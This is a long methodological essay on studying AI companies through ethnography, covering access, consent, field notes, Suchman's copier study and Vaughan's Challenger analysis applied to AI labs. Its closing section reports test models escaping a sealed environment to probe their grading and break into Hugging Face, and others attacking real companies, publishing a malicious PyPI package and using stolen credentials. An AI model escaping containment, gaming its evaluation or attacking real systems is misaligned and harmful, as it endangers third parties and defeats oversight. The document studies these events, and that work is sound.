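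Every substitute for observing a lab from the inside has drawbacks. At public events a fieldworker can hear which questions a speaker from a lab avoids, and afterwards what the speaker's colleagues thought of the answer. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, has reported on San Francisco's AI subcultures. But many people at a conference are recruiting, selling or looking for a job, and speakers tend to describe a safety process as it runs when it is working well.

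Former staff can say things that current staff can't. But many of them left over the issue the ethnographer wants to ask about, and a sample of former staff leaves out the contented colleagues who stayed. Their knowledge also ends when they leave. In this industry, an accurate account of a review process from eighteen months ago may describe a process that no longer exists.

A lawsuit can make public documents that a company's press office would not release. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI released some of the founders' emails from the company's first years, which are more candid than anything on its website. But lawyers choose exhibits to win the case, so records of ordinary meetings stay unpublished. Archives can be a fuller substitute for access to an organization when an official inquiry has collected them, as in Diane Vaughan's study of NASA.

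Companies also reveal some of their plans in routine documents. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that labs guard their strategies but have to advertise for staff. A posting for a camera software engineer suggests a device with a camera. Denain and Hutcheson also found a rapid increase in roles related to selling products. A researcher could similarly use postings to compare the numbers of safety and sales jobs. The counts would only show what companies intend, since a vacancy may stay open for a year and the person hired may end up doing something else.

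Online forums are more useful for studying the AI safety community than for studying companies, because so much of the community's arguing happens there in public. But people write posts for an audience, and those who have given up arguing don't post.

### People, documents and usage data

An account from "inside" a company can rest on very different kinds of access. In the earlier example of the engineer who ticks the box on a safety review, internal documents would contain only the tick. She and her colleagues could explain it, if they remembered and were willing to. Data on how customers later used the model might show that the review had missed something, but probably not why.

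Gideon Lewis-Kraus had access mainly to people when he reported *What Is Claude?* for The New Yorker. He spent months reporting on Anthropic, but outsiders could enter only two of the ten floors it occupied, and someone escorted him even to the bathroom. In a 2026 Texas Public Radio interview, *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?*, he described his "very gracious and gentle and firm PR minders".

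He still learned things he would not have found in the company's policy documents. He said almost everyone felt that Anthropic and the whole industry were moving too fast. Some told him that they should slow down or perhaps stop, and that they would welcome an outside force that made everybody do so. Others thought that if they held back, less scrupulous competitors would take their place. Over six months, one engineer had gone from writing all of his own code to writing none of it.

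These are valuable reports of what people at a frontier lab will tell a visiting journalist. They don't show whether the wish to slow down has ever delayed a release, because he wasn't in the rooms where that would happen. Much of what he saw was a demonstration. For example, a mathematician on the staff told Claude to keep steering a conversation towards bananas and to hide the instruction, then used an internal tool to see what the model was associating with its evasive answers. The tool was real research equipment, but the session was for a guest. Latour, by contrast, had worked in the laboratory he studied.

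Lewis-Kraus distinguishes what he saw from what he was told. After Claude began running a small office shop, staff developed a craze for one-inch tungsten cubes, and he writes that he "was told" the cubes sat on almost all the desks on the floors he couldn't enter. Readers should look for the same distinction in accounts of safety procedures.

Some gaps in his account came from him rather than from the company. When his interviewer asked how people at Anthropic talked about the authors whose books had been used to train Claude, he said he hadn't discussed it much with them, partly because the issue didn't bother him much, and added that his own book was covered by the $1.5 billion settlement. This reflexivity helps readers avoid taking his silence on the subject as evidence that the staff were silent too.

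METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, got much further with documents. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it review non-public evidence and test internal models whose written reasoning it could see. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. I doubt that any ethnographer has had as much access to four frontier labs. METR could offer the companies competent tests of their models, which are useful to them, whereas an ethnographer mainly offers the prospect of a book that might embarrass them. An ethnographer could do her fieldwork at the evaluator instead, but she would then probably be bound by whatever it had promised the labs.

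Usage data has been the hardest for outsiders to get. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) describes three ways to get it: users can donate their own records, and companies can publish reports or share data directly with researchers. Company reports are the most common, but Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that no independent source could corroborate them.

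Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot of direct sharing that the company ran in the spring of 2026. Three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers never saw the conversations, but they wrote questions, such as what task the user was working on, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. Software grouped similar answers into clusters and dropped the small clusters. Anthropic's staff checked the rest, and the researchers received a description of each cluster and its share of the conversations.

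The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted. No fieldworker could establish either figure by sitting in offices. But the data can't show what people did next, such as whether someone who asked Claude about a clause in her lease signed the lease or called a lawyer first.

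Such data have limits for anyone studying risk. The sample left out business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans and people who connect their own software to Claude, and so probably much of the heaviest automated use. Anthropic also removed or redacted some results. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) puts the affected clusters at between 3 and 4.3 per cent of conversations in each study, not counting one question that Anthropic dropped entirely from Oxford's results because the wording had probably misled Claude. Anthropic redacted descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards, which is a sensible precaution but withholds what a researcher studying misuse would most like to read.

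The last limit is that Claude, rather than a researcher, read the conversations. According to the appendix, if a question demands an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one. It might decide, for example, that a user dislikes running because she asked for book recommendations. The groups could test their questions and check the answers on a public set of conversations. But people in that set used AI more casually, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. Nobody could go back to the conversations in the real data to check a doubtful category, the way an ethnographer would go back to her field notes.

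### Agreeing the terms

Most kinds of access involve financial ties. Anthropic paid for the computing in its pilot and chose partners it already knew and trusted. That was reasonable for a first attempt, but it means nobody yet knows how a hostile critic would fare. A researcher employed by the company gets a badge and a desk, but her employer can limit which questions she studies. Another contributor to the panel of Aradau and colleagues noted that researchers who study sexual material in training data may have to ally with projects whose goals they don't share to get inside information. Funding from a university or a public research council avoids some of these problems, but a researcher may still gradually come to see things as her hosts do.

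An organisation's power to veto what a researcher publishes is easier to document. Tow Center's *A Note on Access* gives an unusually exact example from a researcher who studied how three organisations in the news business dealt with data about readers. Chartbeat, which sells such data to newsrooms, let her observe its office on condition that she kept clients' names and data out and let the company review direct quotations and anecdotes. Of the 29 she submitted, Chartbeat left 24 unchanged, cut a line or phrase from three and removed two. It didn't see her analysis in advance. The website Gawker set no such limits. At The New York Times, she could interview individuals but not observe the newsroom.

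The researcher says the cuts made no substantial difference. Readers can't check that, but they can see how much the company changed, which few studies disclose. The count omits any quotations she didn't submit because she expected a refusal. Anthropic's agreements similarly let it object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or factual accuracy, but left the conclusions to the research groups. It also asked for some corrections to how the groups described its method. Fieldworkers should get such limits on a company's review in writing before they start, because they will have less bargaining power once they have a year of notes to lose.

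An ethnographer needs the consent of the people who work at a company as well as the company's permission. A manager may have volunteered her team, and a colleague who wanders into a meeting hasn't agreed to be studied. Consent given for one purpose may also be used for another. In its pilot, Anthropic drew the programming conversations from users who had let it use their data to improve its models, which isn't quite the same as agreeing to take part in a study, even one that publishes only totals. Anthropic also runs research interviews through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer, whose terms allow it to pass participants' data to outside researchers or journalists, subject to the participants' choices. An ethnographer who accepted such material would be relying on consent that she hadn't discussed with the participants herself.

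Anonymity is hardest to provide in a small field, where a job title can identify one person. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) had this problem in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, a study of responsible AI for which they interviewed fourteen people who design or govern AI systems meant to detect human trafficking or help its victims. They refer to each person by a letter and describe employers, job titles, technologies and places only in general terms. A British research council funded the work, their university's ethics committee approved it, and participants consented to recording and could withdraw.

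This probably protects participants from strangers better than from colleagues. Five of the fourteen joined because another interviewee had referred them, so some could guess who else had taken part. Participant N's organisation built a chatbot for people whom an abuser may be monitoring. It has no accounts, includes a quick-exit button, and clears the session after two idle hours. Someone who knows these tools might recognise it, but without those details readers couldn't see how concern for safety had shaped the design. Participant E, who investigates trafficking online, said they would exploit personal data "regardless of any repercussions". Publishing that quotation is risky for E if a colleague recognises who said it.

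Disguising people's identities also makes it harder for readers to judge what they say. When someone at an AI company says that a safety review is a formality, it matters whether she runs the review or has only heard about it. A researcher can often describe what a person has the power to do without giving her title, for example "someone who can delay a release". If only two people at the company can do that, the description could identify her. The researcher should tell her so before the first interview and ask whether she would rather speak on the record.

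## Observing, interviewing and keeping field notes

Once an ethnographer has agreed her terms with an organisation, she spends most of her time sitting in meetings and writing down what happened in them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in detail. The researchers followed three developers for twelve weeks as they built a chatbot to advise university teachers, and paid most attention to how the developers decided whether it was any good. The stakes were low, but people at a frontier lab make the same kinds of decisions about data, tests and raters.

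### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

The team had a project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer. It worked with the university's teaching centre, whose consultants normally advise lecturers in person. A scholar at the centre set the project's aims.

Annalisa Szymanski was with the team from June to August 2025, and everyone knew that she was studying them. She spoke in meetings when she had something useful to add and sometimes helped to run sessions with the consultants, but she wasn't responsible for any part of the product and tried to keep out of design decisions. This role is awkward to hold, but people tend to be guarded around someone who only watches, and a researcher who builds part of the product soon ends up studying her own decisions.

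The team met for half an hour every day to discuss problems that were delaying its work. It also met the scholar from the teaching centre twice a week, once for 30 minutes and once for 75. The researcher attended these meetings and workshops with the consultants. She also read the team's Slack channels, emails and shared documents, because people often settled things there between meetings. She observed for 70.8 hours in all. If every regular meeting took place, those meetings took up about 51 hours, leaving about 20 for workshops, planning sessions and smaller conversations. The total is less than two full working weeks, so she could follow one phase of one project closely but can't have seen much of what the developers did alone at their desks.

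She made quick notes during each meeting and wrote them up the same day, before she could forget who had said what. The full notes always had the same headings: actors, activities, artefacts (such as documents and prompts), decision points, rationales, tensions or trade-offs, and follow-ups. This makes it easy to compare a meeting in June with one in August, but the headings also affect what the researcher notices. Someone looking for decisions, for example, may miss a check that the team dropped without anyone deciding to.

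Every week she wrote a memo on what she thought was going on, and she reread the old ones to see whether her interpretation had drifted. If a researcher writes in June that the consultants are short of time, and in August that the project can manage without them, she needs to know whether the evidence changed or she has just picked up the developers' view.

She also asked people short questions straight after meetings. Towards the end she held interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with the three developers, the scholar and some of the consultants. She took many of the questions from her notes. For example, she had watched the team argue about when a language model could replace an expert rater, so she asked each developer when they thought it could.

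She labelled passages in the notes and transcripts with short codes, such as "refining evaluation criteria". She grouped the codes into subthemes, such as "ethical barriers to real data", and combined those into broader themes. Her co-authors discussed the themes with her, but they didn't measure whether a second person would have given the same passages the same codes. She and her three co-authors are computer scientists, and she had already worked on bringing experts into the evaluation of language models. They could therefore be expected to conclude that experts matter, so their less flattering findings, such as how little effect the experts' workshops had, deserve more weight.

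### What the developers did

Szymanski and colleagues found that the developers improvised ways to collect example conversations, expanded that set with synthetic data, wrote scoring criteria with the experts, and divided the scoring among the experts, themselves and a language model.

The developers wanted "gold standard" examples of consultants giving advice, both to train the chatbot and to test it. They considered recording real consultations but gave up the idea because recording might have put lecturers off or changed what they said. They then staged a few conversations, but the transcripts took too much work to clean. Finally, they built a second chatbot that played a lecturer with a problem, and 18 experts typed replies to it, producing more than 130 conversations. One expert said the problems became repetitive and reported managing only two or three at a time.

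The developers judged that 130 conversations were too few for training, so they generated 1,000 synthetic ones modelled on them. They were short of time and didn't evaluate the synthetic conversations directly. They only looked at what the chatbot produced after training on them.

The team used another language model as a judge to score the chatbot, which is now common practice. The developers drafted the judge's criteria from online guides to good teaching advice, then revised them in three 90-minute workshops with two experts each. The experts disagreed with some of the judge's scores, but they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see the new scores, so they mostly made small edits to the wording.

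The team also asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers themselves. The experts found this tedious because they had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied and justify every score. The developers took over the rating because they thought the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. They adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones. The technical lead explained that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, they would try another that might distinguish their chatbot from the GPT model used for comparison.

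A published evaluation would probably have reported, accurately, that the team trained the chatbot on expert-based conversations, developed the criteria with experts, and used a judge that agreed fairly well with human raters. Readers wouldn't learn that developers had stood in for the experts, that nobody had checked the synthetic conversations first, or that the team had adjusted the judge to produce the agreement. They would also see only the criteria the team kept. Dropping a criterion that both models satisfy is sensible when comparing them, but it could be a mistake in a safety test, because a later version of the model might fail that criterion without anyone noticing.

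Interviews would have caught more of this. The technical lead described the change of criteria in an interview, and the project manager explained why the recordings had fallen through. Both make good stories, with a problem and a clever solution. Interviews would have been most likely to miss the unchecked synthetic data, since people seldom think to mention something they didn't do. An expert might also say sincerely that she had helped to write the criteria, and only someone who compared the drafts would see how little had changed. Szymanski and colleagues don't report which source first revealed each practice, so this is partly guesswork.

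### The photocopier

The best-known demonstration of why observation is needed comes from Xerox, where users had complained that a large photocopier was "too complicated". This baffled the designers, because even a complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) recounts spending about 20 hours in offices watching new users. They were visibly confused, but she was as confused as they were, so she couldn't work out why from watching and taking notes, and decided she needed video.

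The study that followed used a version of the copier with an "expert help system". The system prompted the user to specify what she wanted to copy, selected a plan for the job, and displayed the instructions one step at a time. It moved to the next step when the copier's sensors detected the right change, such as someone closing a cover. Suchman gave first-time users tasks that she had seen cause trouble in offices, left them alone with the machine and filmed them. She encouraged people to work in pairs, because two people sharing a job that one could do alone have to keep telling each other what they think is happening. The researcher can hear their reasoning without interrupting.

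She set out the films in four columns. The first held the users' actions that the machine couldn't detect, mostly talking, pointing and reading. The second held the few it could detect. The third held what the machine showed or did in response, and the fourth held the designers' rationale for that response. The two middle columns therefore contained everything that passed between the users and the machine.

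In one film, two people wanted four copies of a document several pages long. Older copiers took one page at a time, but this one needed the whole stack at once. They put in only the first page. The sensors registered paper, the display showed the instruction to press Start, and four copies came out. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, looking at the display. The display showed that the copies had been made, so she said "Okay" and put in the second page. She was waiting for the program to continue, but it couldn't until she emptied the tray.

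Her question in the first column reveals the misunderstanding, but everything in the second column looks correct. Suchman calls this a "garden path", where a mistake goes unnoticed when someone makes it and is hard to trace once it causes trouble.

The designers had assumed that a user who follows instructions is carrying out the plan behind them. Suchman argues that this confuses plans with situated action, which is what people do as they respond to their circumstances. A plan has to be vague, because nobody can foresee all the circumstances. She compares instructions to a shopping list, which specifies what to buy but not which aisle to try first or how to choose between brands. In her view, plans are useful but neither determine what people do nor fully describe it afterwards.

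Her point about describing actions afterwards explains a common weakness of interviews. People looking back on their work tend to describe it as following the plan and leave out whatever they improvised. A tester who explains how her team evaluates a model will probably go through the stages of the official procedure. She is answering honestly, but the procedure is the easiest way to describe the work, and she may no longer notice that she reruns a test when it crashes or skims transcripts that resemble ones she has already read. If she reruns only the tests that crash on difficult questions, that habit could change the result.

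Suchman rejected interview reports as data on situated action, which is too strict for most fieldwork on AI. Few companies would let an outsider film the meeting where they decide on a release, and the film wouldn't show what people had agreed the week before. The mixture of notes, documents and late interviews in the chatbot study is less exact than film, but it lets a researcher follow a decision over several weeks.

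### Supervising an agent, in four columns

The copier could detect very little about its users, whereas a current AI agent can read a typed question and ask one back. But a person who supervises an agent often communicates with it through a single button, and then the four columns are still useful. In this invented case, a clerk at an insurance company approves payments that an agent proposes:

| What the clerk does that the agent can't detect | What the agent can detect | What the clerk can see | What the system's designers assumed |
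|---|---|---|---|
| | | "Pay claim 1143, £290?" | The clerk will check the claim |
| Opens the claim in another window and compares the amounts | Clicks "Approve" | "Paid. Pay claim 1144, £290?" | Approval means that she has checked it |
| Says to a colleague, "Didn't we just pay them?" He says, "It would have flagged it" | | The same request | |
| Goes back to her screen | Clicks "Approve" | "Paid. Reviewer raised no objection" | A person has ruled out a duplicate |

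This is another garden path. The clerk assumes the agent has looked for duplicates because it gave no warning, and the designers assumed she had looked because she approved the payment. The company may have paid the same claim twice, and its log shows a person approving each payment. She asked her colleague because he was sitting next to her. If she had typed her question to the agent instead, it would probably have understood and checked.

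If an interviewer asked the clerk about her job, she might well say that she checks every payment, which is roughly what she believes. An observer sitting beside her would hear the question to the colleague, but would also need the agent's log, because most of the agent's work happens where neither of them can see it. Suchman wrote that the copier's view of its user was like looking through a keyhole, and the clerk now has much the same view of the agent.

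### A page of field notes

Most ethnographers have to work from notes rather than film, so their notes need to separate what happened from how the researcher interpreted it. The following invented note describes a meeting at a small AI company about a test of whether a model refuses to help people break into computers. A program called a grader marks each answer as a refusal or a failure.

1. 14:05. Five people in the room, one on video. T. has the results on the screen: 46 refusals out of 50.
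2. T. scrolls past the four failures without opening them.
3. R. asks if anyone has read them. Nobody answers for about five seconds.
4. T. says they are "grader noise" and that the same thing happened last month.
5. R. isn't convinced.
6. M. says the release is on Thursday, so they should "just note it".
7. T. types "4 grader errors" into the results sheet.
8. The team no longer treats a failure as news about the model.
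9. In the corridor afterwards, R. tells me she would have pushed harder if M. hadn't been there.
10. Ask T. who read last month's failures.

Lines 1, 2, 3 and 7 are observations that anyone else in the room could confirm or dispute. Lines 4, 6 and 9 are participants' views. The researcher heard T. say "grader noise", but she doesn't know whether the grader was wrong. Lines 5 and 8 are her own inferences, and line 10 is a reminder.

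Line 5 is risky because it reads like observation. She would do better to write that R. looked at T. for a moment and then went back to her laptop, since R. may have had a message to answer. The later conversation in the corridor gives line 5 some support. Line 8 is the sentence most likely to end up in a published article, but it has the least evidence. It rests on a single meeting, and T. may have read all four failures that morning.

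Line 7 matters most for safety. T.'s opinion has become an entry in the company's records, and a colleague who opens the sheet next month will probably take "4 grader errors" for a finding, as would a researcher who had only the documents.

### Using AI to do the fieldwork

Language models can now do some of this work, and researchers have tested them most directly in interviews. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either a person or a small language model about asking for help with their studies. In about the same time, the model asked 31 questions on average, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and collected 65 per cent more text. The answers were about equally specific, though the study was too small to rule out a sizeable human advantage. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the model skipped questions,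 while none of the other 21 did.

The human interviewers had some training but weren't experts, and because the interviews were typed, they couldn't hear tone of voice or see facial expressions. But the model was tiny by current standards. It had also malfunctioned on the first day, and the researchers discarded those four interviews and revised the system. In a market-research comparison, *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), AI interviewers covered more themes than human ones in three of four parts of the interview. The human interviewers went deeper in the part about context and feelings, which an ethnographer would care about most. The choice of model matters too. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 drew out less detail than a fixed list of follow-up questions.

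An AI interviewer could speak to everyone at a company in the same week, which no ethnographer can do. But people can recite the official procedure to it as easily as to a human interviewer. It would also have no reason to ask T. about the four failures unless someone who had been in the meeting told it about them.

A model could also code notes. It could search twelve weeks of Slack messages for every occasion when someone dropped a criterion, or act as the second coder that the chatbot study lacked. *AI and Business Anthropology* (Artz and Gamwell, 2026) introduces nine essays whose contributors disagree about how much to rely on models. Robert Morais recommends using models for tasks such as analysing transcripts, provided the anthropologist makes the final judgement. Autumn McDonald warns about bias and cites evidence that language models are more likely than people to favour options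 presented by other language models. That bias could distort the coding at a company whose staff write their documents with AI.

Some researchers refuse to use generative AI in their qualitative work at all. Szymanski and colleagues took their method of analysis from Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who co-wrote a 2025 article called *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*.

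Confidentiality is also a practical problem, because a researcher who studies Anthropic and pastes her field notes into Claude is sending them to the company she studies. Guven and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by running an open model on their own machines. This also let them keep using the same version, whereas a company can change its model halfway through a study.

Udupa's *Prompt Ethnography* (2026), a chapter in the *Handbook on Anthropology and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers study AI models by conversing with them and following public controversies about them, in order to infer why the models produce what they do on political subjects. Her *Grok and the right-wing incursion of generative AI* (2026) applies this method to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. In July 2025, just after its company had changed it to give "politically incorrect" answers, Grok called itself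 "MechaHitler" and produced antisemitic posts. Udupa argues that such output comes from political choices about training data and values, and that blaming "human communication" in general hides those choices.

She is probably right about Grok, but the strongest evidence is the timing of the company's update, which nobody could have learned by prompting the model. Conversations with a model show what it will produce, but finding out who decided on a change and what that person expected it to do requires consulting documents or people. The method's name is also misleading, since the researcher needn't spend any time with the people who made the model or use it.

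In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious proposal, which is to use language models to produce and process thick descriptions by the million. They argue that large organisations see people mainly through numbers, which strip away context. A music service, for instance, records how often someone plays a song but not whether she is working or having friends round. Thick description keeps the context, but until now only people could write it, so there was never enough of it to guide a large system. As a first step, Kommers and colleagues suggest having a model devise a coding scheme for each new situation and apply it, while professional human coders check a sample.

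This could be useful where the context is already in the text, as it often is in complaints or incident reports. It would work badly on a log that shows only that an engineer ticked a box, because the model would have to invent what the tick meant. It could still write a fluent paragraph, and a manager reading a thousand of these couldn't tell which were invented. Kommers and colleagues list several dangers, including that a government could use the same tools to monitor what its citizens think. They also draw on the philosopher Donna Haraway, who argues that all knowledge comes from a particular position, and object that one system interpreting everybody may impose a single way of seeing.

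In a study of AI, the ethnographer may be trying to examine that way of seeing. Language models learn from a great deal of writing by engineers and AI researchers, and AI companies then train them further. A model coding the invented field note might label line 4 "grader error" because engineers talk that way. The label would present T.'s opinion as a fact, as the results sheet did.

Human coders can make the same mistake, especially if they are computer scientists. But different research teams have different blind spots, whereas a hundred teams using the same model could all make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. A researcher can look for such mistakes by giving the same pages to a model, an engineer and someone from outside the industry, such as a hospital auditor, and rereading the passages they code differently. She can also ask the model for other explanations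 of line 8 and go back to the company to check them.

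## Explaining how organisations come to accept danger

In the invented field note, the team "no longer treats a failure as news about the model". To justify "no longer", the researcher would have to find out how the team treated failures a year earlier, what it did with each one after that, and what people thought they were doing at the time. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan answered questions of this kind about NASA without having attended any of the meetings. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) retraces how she did it and where she went wrong.

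### A hypothesis of wrongdoing

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed to hold back hot gas. A presidential commission found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued the night before against launching in the cold. They advised against any launch below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. O-rings had been coming back damaged for years. The commission's report gave the impression that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly broken safety rules and then kept quiet about the dispute.

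Vaughan was writing a book comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. She also wanted a case from an organisation not run for profit, and NASA looked ideal. Her theory was that competition and scarcity push organisations to break rules, that their structure gives people the opportunity, and that regulators fail to deter them. She expected the case to fill one chapter.

Vaughan started with newspaper reports and then the first volume of the commission's report, which she treated as primary data. She came to regard this as a mistake, because the volume was a 250-page summary of how the commission had interpreted the evidence. The evidence itself included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents in the National Archives, and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews conducted by government investigators. Nearly 60 per cent of the people they interviewed never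 testified to the commission. Vaughan watched videos of the hearings, requested the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch, and did many interviews of her own.

In the thirteenth month she tested her hypothesis. Her definition of misconduct required broken rules, so she compared the three most controversial apparent violations with NASA's written procedures. In all three cases people had followed the rules, and she abandoned the hypothesis.

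The commission had misunderstood NASA's language. After severe O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager then waived it before each flight up to Challenger. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had completed the review.

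Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. But the commission had looked only at those charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, and then a 1981 document that explained them. Engineers had to state whether the risks that remained after their precautions were acceptable, so the phrase showed that they had completed the procedure. Similarly, when the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo, he was using the official category for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, which included more than 700 parts. When people at NASA wanted to alarm one another, they said a launch might mean "a bad day".

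Anyone reading an AI company's files would need to learn its language in the same way before drawing conclusions from a word like "critical". Vaughan's discovery doesn't clear NASA of blame, because if the rules let a manager waive the same constraint flight after flight without a repair, they were part of the problem.

### How O-ring damage became an accepted risk

Vaughan started again and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 in the order in which people had made them. In earlier research she had sorted interview passages by topic, but here that would have separated each decision from the ones that led to it. Working chronologically, she found a sequence that recurred launch after launch:

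1. Engineers examined the boosters after a flight and found O-ring damage that they hadn't expected.
2. They treated it as a possible sign of danger.
3. They analysed the damage, and in some cases made a repair.
4. On the strength of the analysis, engineers and managers agreed that the risk was acceptable. The first time they did this, they also set a numerical standard.
5. The shuttle flew again and returned, and the decision became a precedent for accepting such damage in future.

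The engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, whereas an outsider would have compared it with the original design, which allowed for none. This is the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to accept a known departure from its safety standards because no disaster has followed.

People at NASA believed that their analysis and the successful flights had shown the joints to be safe enough, unlike a gambler, who knows he may lose and bets anyway. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves accepted the earlier damage in charts they prepared. They were not reckless about schedules either. NASA had already delayed Challenger three times, and the same booster engineers had once caused a two-month delay. Feynman was right that surviving one flight is poor evidence about the next, but the people who reasoned this way were sincere.

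The distinction affects the remedy, because NASA could replace managers who gambled, but if ordinary procedures led competent people to a false belief, their replacements would probably come to believe it too. Vaughan ended her 1996 book by warning that renewed budget pressure was recreating the old conditions, and in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after foam damaged its wing. Her prediction was impressive, though a theory of reckless managers would also have predicted another accident.

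She still had to explain why the sequence continued for so long. Part of her answer was what she called the culture of production, in which engineers and managers took it for granted that safety had to compete with cost and schedule. One booster manager told her that he spent much more of his day on parachutes than on the joints, where "we were just eroding O-rings". If a parachute failed, he explained, the booster sank, and that was expensive.

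The other part was structural secrecy, which means that an organisation's structure keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even when nobody conceals it. Everyone involved knew about the O-ring damage. But while engineers at the lowest of four levels of review argued for a day over thick packages of charts, the top level saw only two pages and spent ten minutes on them. The warnings were also hard to interpret. Several undamaged flights might follow a repair, or the damage might have a cause that seemed unlikely to recur. By the time damage became frequent, people were used to it.

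When Vaughan reconstructed the teleconference on the eve of the launch from the accounts of all 34 participants, she found the same pattern. They treated the cold as one more anomaly and dealt with it as they had dealt with the others.

### Checking the explanation

Vaughan then compared NASA with her other cases. She found competitive pressure and failed oversight, as in corporate crime, but no rule-breaking. She therefore revised her theory to give more weight to past decisions and to what people took for granted. She also saw a similarity to her earlier study of separating couples, in which the partner about to be left misses warning signs that are mixed, weak or routine. She suggests that the concept might also explain how social workers get used to signs of abuse in foster families, or how Victorian attitudes to sex gave way to modern ones. Used this broadly, the concept covers almost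 any gradual change, so anyone who applies it to AI needs to say what would count against it.

She sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, and none disputed the facts in any important way. But Boisjoly told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because if the organisation's structure produces everyone's beliefs, it is hard to explain why he argued harder than anyone else against the launch, and hard to hold anyone responsible.

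Other researchers can learn from the commission's errors. It had three months, searched the documents by keyword, and relied on investigators to suggest witnesses. Of the 15 working engineers in the teleconference, only the seven who opposed the launch testified. Vaughan had ten years, but no women appeared in the technical records, and she later regretted not interviewing women in other jobs at NASA when she considered whether a macho culture had contributed.

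### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are liable to drift in the same way, however capable their models become. They draw on Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. From these and the wider literature they take four mechanisms:

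- **Production pressure.** People who want to go slowly have to prove that there is a danger, when others should have to prove that it is safe to proceed. In AI, the pressure comes from competition among a few companies and between the United States and China.
- **False assurance from past success.** Each release that causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even though the next model can do more.
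- **Structural secrecy.** At Three Mile Island, operators handled small faults informally, and what they knew never reached people who could have acted on it. In AI companies, safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release.
- **Weakened independent oversight.** Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI companies largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

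Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards disaster. The NASA case shows that this can happen, but the claim is hard to test. If both breaking the rules and following them can be signs of drift, researchers have to look for something other than compliance.

They accept that the published sources they rely on could also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. For example, a company might revise its safety policy because it learned something about its models or because a rival was about to overtake it. They propose comparing the dates and direction of many revisions with new safety findings and with competitors' moves. That would help, but in 2026 the findings and the moves often came in the same month. Someone who had sat in on the drafting could say which one the drafters talked about.

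Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively, as they do after disasters. The cases can help explain how drift works, but not how often it leads to disaster. Airlines fly every day with minor faults that an approved list permits, and almost all of those flights land safely. To estimate the danger, a researcher would also need to study organisations that faced the same pressures and tolerated known faults but never had a disaster.

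The Boeing case also fits Vaughan's account less well than the other two. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about the software involved in the crashes. That deception is much closer to the misconduct Vaughan first expected to find at NASA than to what she found.

### Agents in other people's systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, hundreds of agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was grading them.

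Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in 141,006 test runs, and the company later discovered a fourth, from January. In each case the task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

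Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

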